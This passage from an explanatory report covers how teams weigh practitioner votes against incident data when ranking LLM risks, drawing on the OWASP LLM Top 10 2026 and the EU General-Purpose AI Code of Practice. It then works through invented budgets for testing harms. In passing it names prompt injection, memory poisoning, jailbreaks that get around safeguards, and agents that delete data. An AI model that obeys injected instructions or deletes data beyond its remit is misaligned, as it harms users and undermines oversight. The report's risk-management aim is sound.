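Suppose one risk scores 1 in the vote and −1 in the incident data, and another scores 0 and 1.8. Their blended scores are 0.5 and 0.45, so the first still ranks higher. The incident data can reverse the vote's ranking of two risks only if the gap between their incident scores is more than three times the gap between their vote scores. The data therefore have less influence than a reader might expect from their 25% weight. If the two signals were unrelated, the vote would account for 90% of the variation in the blended scores, because variance depends on the squares of the weights.

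The vote alone set the positions of three risks: data and model poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how an application stores and retrieves text for a model) and unbounded consumption (letting someone run up huge computing costs). Nearly all the recorded incidents for each came from one kind of database, so Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many incidents were missing. Ignoring the data was reasonable here, since few records might have meant only that the databases were a poor place to look.

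### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

The agreement score between the two rankings was 0.20, where 0 means chance. Its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two may agree moderately or not at all. The table shows five of the ten risks on the final list, and the last column gives their ranks among all 20 candidates.

| Risk | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 | Vote and incident data |
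|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1st in the vote, 12th in incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Near the top of both |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than a model needs) | 6 | 3 | Broad agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Vote only |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 13th in the vote, 2nd in incidents |

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection exploits to good defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Lambros gives another reason in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular versions of products, whereas prompt injection exploits the way models handle text in general,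 so there is often no version to list. Both explanations are plausible, but we would need figures on blocked attacks to know how much good defences contribute to the low number.

The high incident rank for misinformation is uncertain because it rests on AIAAIC's reports, and nobody had checked how accurately the models sorted those. For 16 of the 20 risks, Lambros and Wilson also had no measurement of what share of the relevant AIAAIC reports the models had found. They assumed it was about 1%, which scales up the counts many times over. A political deepfake could also fit any of three categories, so misinformation's count depends partly on which one a model assigned it to.

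The incident data changed the final list very little. The clearest case of its influence is misinformation, which rose two places despite a poor vote, but Lambros and Wilson found that the blended scores could not reliably separate it from the three risks below it. Unbounded consumption rose four places, more than any other risk, but its own incidents did not contribute to the rise. The data did narrow the gap between the top two risks, and a simpler way of blending votes with incident data puts sensitive information disclosure ahead of prompt injection.

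The blend also did not affect which risks the list covers, because it only reordered the ten carried over from 2025. Practitioners ranked persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in a model's long-term memory, fourth of the 20 candidates. It still has no entry of its own, though Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the prompt injection entry now covers memory. Another 2,394 of the sorted incidents, such as mistaken facial recognition matches, fitted none of the 20 risks. A team responsible for more than LLM security would need to cover some of these too.

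### Whether the 75/25 split is justified

According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project's leaders favoured the vote because the list is meant to express a consensus and because one noisy year of incident data could wrongly override practitioners' judgment. These are good reasons to give the vote more weight, but they would support a 60/40 or 90/10 split just as well. The vote is also noisy, because only about 29 people answered the survey behind the ranking, although hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

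Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" because four other language models sorted the incidents no better than the original method did. This is evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of model. But it can't support the vote, which would be the same whichever model sorted the incidents, and it doesn't test the weights. Also, one person, who had helped build the ranking, wrote the answer key for this check.

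The 75/25 split is therefore a defensible choice, but not a finding. A team that copies the method should recalculate its ranking with several other splits and report which positions change. It could also weight the incident data for each risk by the quality of the records. OWASP did a crude version of this by ignoring the data for three risks.

Lambros advises companies against allocating money by rankings. He would spend first where the vote and the incidents agree, then adjust for the company's own exposure. This makes sense for safeguards, but disagreement can be a better reason to spend money on tests, because a test may help settle which side is right, while another test of a risk that everyone already accepts may change nothing.

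### Dividing 100 units among four harms

An invented example shows how much the choice of evidence matters. A team has 100 units of effort, such as days of testers' time, to divide among four harms. Expected harm is the estimated number of events per year multiplied by their average severity, on a scale where one fabricated citation scores 1.

| | Fabricated citations | Dangerous self-harm replies | Data deletion by agents | Mass-casualty misuse |
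|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 600 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| **Units by records** | **80** | **8** | **12** | **0** |
| Estimated events a year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Average severity | 1 | 5 | 4 | 50,000,000 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| **Units by expected harm** | **5** | **50** | **20** | **25** |

Fabricated citations drop from 80 units to 5, partly because they are less severe and partly because a larger share of them is recorded (about 6%, compared with 0.3% of the self-harm replies).

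The team could estimate the number of events for the first three harms from usage data and tests. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by the share of real queries that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In the public WildChat conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries. Multiplying gives failures in about 0.001% and 0.9% of all queries, a difference of roughly 800-fold. (The paper prints 0.12% for sexual content, but its own formula gives 0.9%.)

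Nobody can estimate the chance of mass-casualty misuse this way. The figure of 0.001 events a year (a 0.1% annual chance) is a guess, and the whole allocation depends on it.

| Annual chance of mass-casualty misuse | Fabricated citations | Dangerous self-harm replies | Data deletion by agents | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6 | 65 | 26 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 1% | 2 | 15 | 6 | 77 |

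The probability estimate could well be ten times too high or too low, since the middle half of one expert panel's forecasts of a major outbreak spanned a factor of 200. If the team considers all three chances equally likely, their average is 0.37% and mass-casualty misuse gets 55 units, so the middle row is not a safe compromise. An error in the severity of mass-casualty misuse would have the same effect as an error in its probability by the same factor.

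In every row, though, self-harm replies get 2.5 times as many units as data deletion and ten times as many as fabricated citations. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same measures as most important, and that this may be enough to set priorities. The team can be fairly confident that 80 units for fabricated citations is far too many, even though it can't say whether mass-casualty misuse should get 3 units or 77.

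### The value of a test

Expected harm is a measure of how bad a problem is, but a team also needs to know how much good another test would do. A test reduces harm only if someone acts on the result:

**value of a test = chance that the result changes a decision × harm avoided by the change**

Suppose the team has thoroughly tested replies about self-harm but has never tested whether its agents delete data. It is considering a new round of tests for each.

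| | Dangerous self-harm replies | Data deletion by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance that the results change a decision | 2% | 30% |
| Share of the harm that the change would prevent | 10% | 50% |
| Value of the round | 200 | 6,000 |
| Cost | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Value per unit | 200 | 2,000 |

The next unit of evaluation effort does ten times as much good on data deletion as on self-harm replies, even though self-harm replies cause more harm. The team still shouldn't necessarily move its whole budget to data deletion, because the value of further deletion tests will fall as the team learns more, and a new model could make the old self-harm results obsolete.

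A team usually learns the most from its first tests of a harm. If a model fails 10% of the time, going from 30 independent tests to 60 raises the chance of catching at least one failure only from 96% to 99.8%. The second 30 would be more useful if the team needed to measure the failure rate precisely, for example to decide whether it was below a limit for release.

One set of tests can also provide evidence about several harms, as when a jailbreak gets around the safeguards on both self-harm and weapons. A test is worth little to a company that would release the model whatever the result, though regulators or customers might still act on a published result.

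Tests can check whether a model gives dangerous help and whether its safeguards hold, and either result could delay a release, even though no affordable test can measure a 0.1% annual chance of a mass-casualty attack.

The chances in the table are also guesses. A team can improve them by recording how often each type of test has led to a fix, a delay or a new safeguard. A test that has changed nothing in three years may still be worth keeping as a check that a safeguard works, but it probably doesn't need half the budget.

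### Minimum shares, caps and a reserve

A team can limit the damage from a bad guess by setting a few rules before it calculates each harm's share of the budget. A minimum share ensures that harms with no records still get some testing. A cap limits how much of the budget can depend on one unsupported guess. The team also holds some of the budget in reserve to test for problems that nobody has listed.

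Suppose the team in the example keeps 10 units in reserve, gives mass-casualty misuse 15 to 30 units, and divides the rest according to expected harm.

| Annual chance of mass-casualty misuse | Fabricated citations | Dangerous self-harm replies | Data deletion by agents | Mass-casualty misuse | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 45 | 18 | 22.5 | 10 |
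| 1% | 4 | 40 | 16 | 30 | 10 |

A hundredfold change in the guess now only doubles the share for mass-casualty misuse, and the other shares barely change. The 15, 30 and 10 are choices, like OWASP's 75/25, but anyone reviewing the budget can see and dispute them.

OWASP's separate list for web applications is a precedent for prioritizing a risk with few recorded cases. According to Primeau (2026), weaknesses in the software supply chain had the fewest occurrences in OWASP's data because they are hard to test for at scale. OWASP moved them up the list anyway because practitioners voted them a top concern. The data also supported the decision, since the known flaws in that category had the highest average scores for impact and ease of exploitation.

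A minimum share has to be large enough for a useful test. If the smallest trial that could change a decision about biological weapons takes 15 units, a minimum of 5 is not enough to run it. The team could combine its shares from several rounds or run the trial jointly with another organisation. It can't set a minimum for every conceivable harm, so it should set them only for harms that are severe or would be hard to notice without testing.

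The main objection to a cap is that the alarming guess may be right. If the annual chance is 1%, dividing effort by expected harm would assign 77 units, but the cap allows only 30. The shortfall matters less if the first 30 units go to the most informative tests, but it could still be serious. The team should therefore raise the cap when separate evidence supports the guess, such as a similar estimate from a second panel of forecasters with a good record, or a trial in which novices using AI complete dangerous laboratory work.

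Part of the reserve should pay for open-ended testing, in which testers look for any worrying behaviour instead of checking a list. Yu and colleagues suggest automated tools that keep varying a prompt, simulations in which several AI agents interact, and a way for outsiders to submit failures. The rest can pay for quick tests when a new kind of incident appears between reviews. Without a reserve, the team would have to fund those tests by cutting testing for another harm, and the easiest testing to cut is often for a harm with no recent incidents.

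### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also separates the decision to cover a harm from the number of incidents. The code is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

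An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They must assess all four even if a database contains no cases, so in the 100-unit example a company would have to assess the risk of biological weapons even though that risk has zero records.

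Incident data help to identify the other risks. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for companies that follow the Code, draws on post-release monitoring data, serious incident reports, information from regulators and research institutes, and general information not tied to a particular model. Under the framework, companies also use incident databases, scientific literature and expert advice to analyse the risks they have identified.

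The Code doesn't convert any of this into shares of a testing budget. It calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define them. A company could therefore follow the Code and still spend far too much on whichever of its risks gets the most publicity. METR's *Safety Security Framework Diff* (2025), another template based on the Code, includes open-ended testing and safety margins, which gives some support to the case for a reserve.

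### Recording and reviewing the weights

A team can't tell later whether a weight was reasonable unless it writes down the reasons at the time. This invented entry covers data deletion.

| What to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimated events, with a range | 10,000 a year; plausible range 3,000 to 30,000 |
| Severity, and who judged it | 4; three engineers who restore lost data |
| Sources | Usage logs, incident records and a customer survey |
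| Weakest input | The share of agents that can reach a live database, which one manager guessed |
| Decision that the tests could change | Whether agents must ask permission before they delete files |
| Minimum share or cap | None |
| What would change the weight | Use of agents doubles, or most customers start keeping backups |

The team can check how much the weakest input matters by recalculating the allocation with that input at both ends of its range. It can keep its guess if the shares hardly change, but if they change a lot, an afternoon spent finding a better figure may be more useful than several tests.

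How often to revisit the weights depends on how quickly the evidence changes. OWASP updates its web list only every three years because data are hard to get, according to Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026). That is too slow for a company whose models gain new abilities every few months. Under METR's sample policy, a company reviews its whole safety framework at least once a year and after any material change. According to the research centre CSET, companies following the Code repeat their risk assessments around major deployment decisions. A team could reasonably review its weights on the same schedule, and also whenever use of a product doubles, a safeguard changes or a test gives an unexpected result.

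After a new incident, the team should quickly check whether the portfolio tests the mechanism involved. If it doesn't, the team can use the reserve to add a test that week. The team should change the weights only if the incident changes one of the logged estimates. Suppose a group of lawsuits triples the records of dangerous self-harm replies from 60 to 180. The raw-count rule would raise that harm's share from 8 units to 21. The expected-harm rule would keep it at 50, unless the court papers showed that the replies were more common or more harmful than the team had estimated.

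Several patterns suggest that a portfolio is following publicity:

- A harm gains units after heavy news coverage, although none of its logged estimates has changed.
- A harm loses units once the coverage fades, even though people use the product as much as before.
- Most new tests copy the details of one famous case, such as the same product, the same type of user and the same wording.
- The reserve goes to whatever was in the news that quarter, and none of it pays for open-ended testing.
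- Harms with no records are the first to lose units whenever the budget shrinks.

Once a year, the team can also compare changes in its weight for each harm with changes in news coverage and in the estimated number of events. If the weights have followed the coverage more closely than they have followed the estimates, someone should explain why. There may be a good reason, since a news investigation can reveal facts that no usage log contains. The reviewer can ask whether the team would have made the same change if it had learned those facts from an ordinary internal report.
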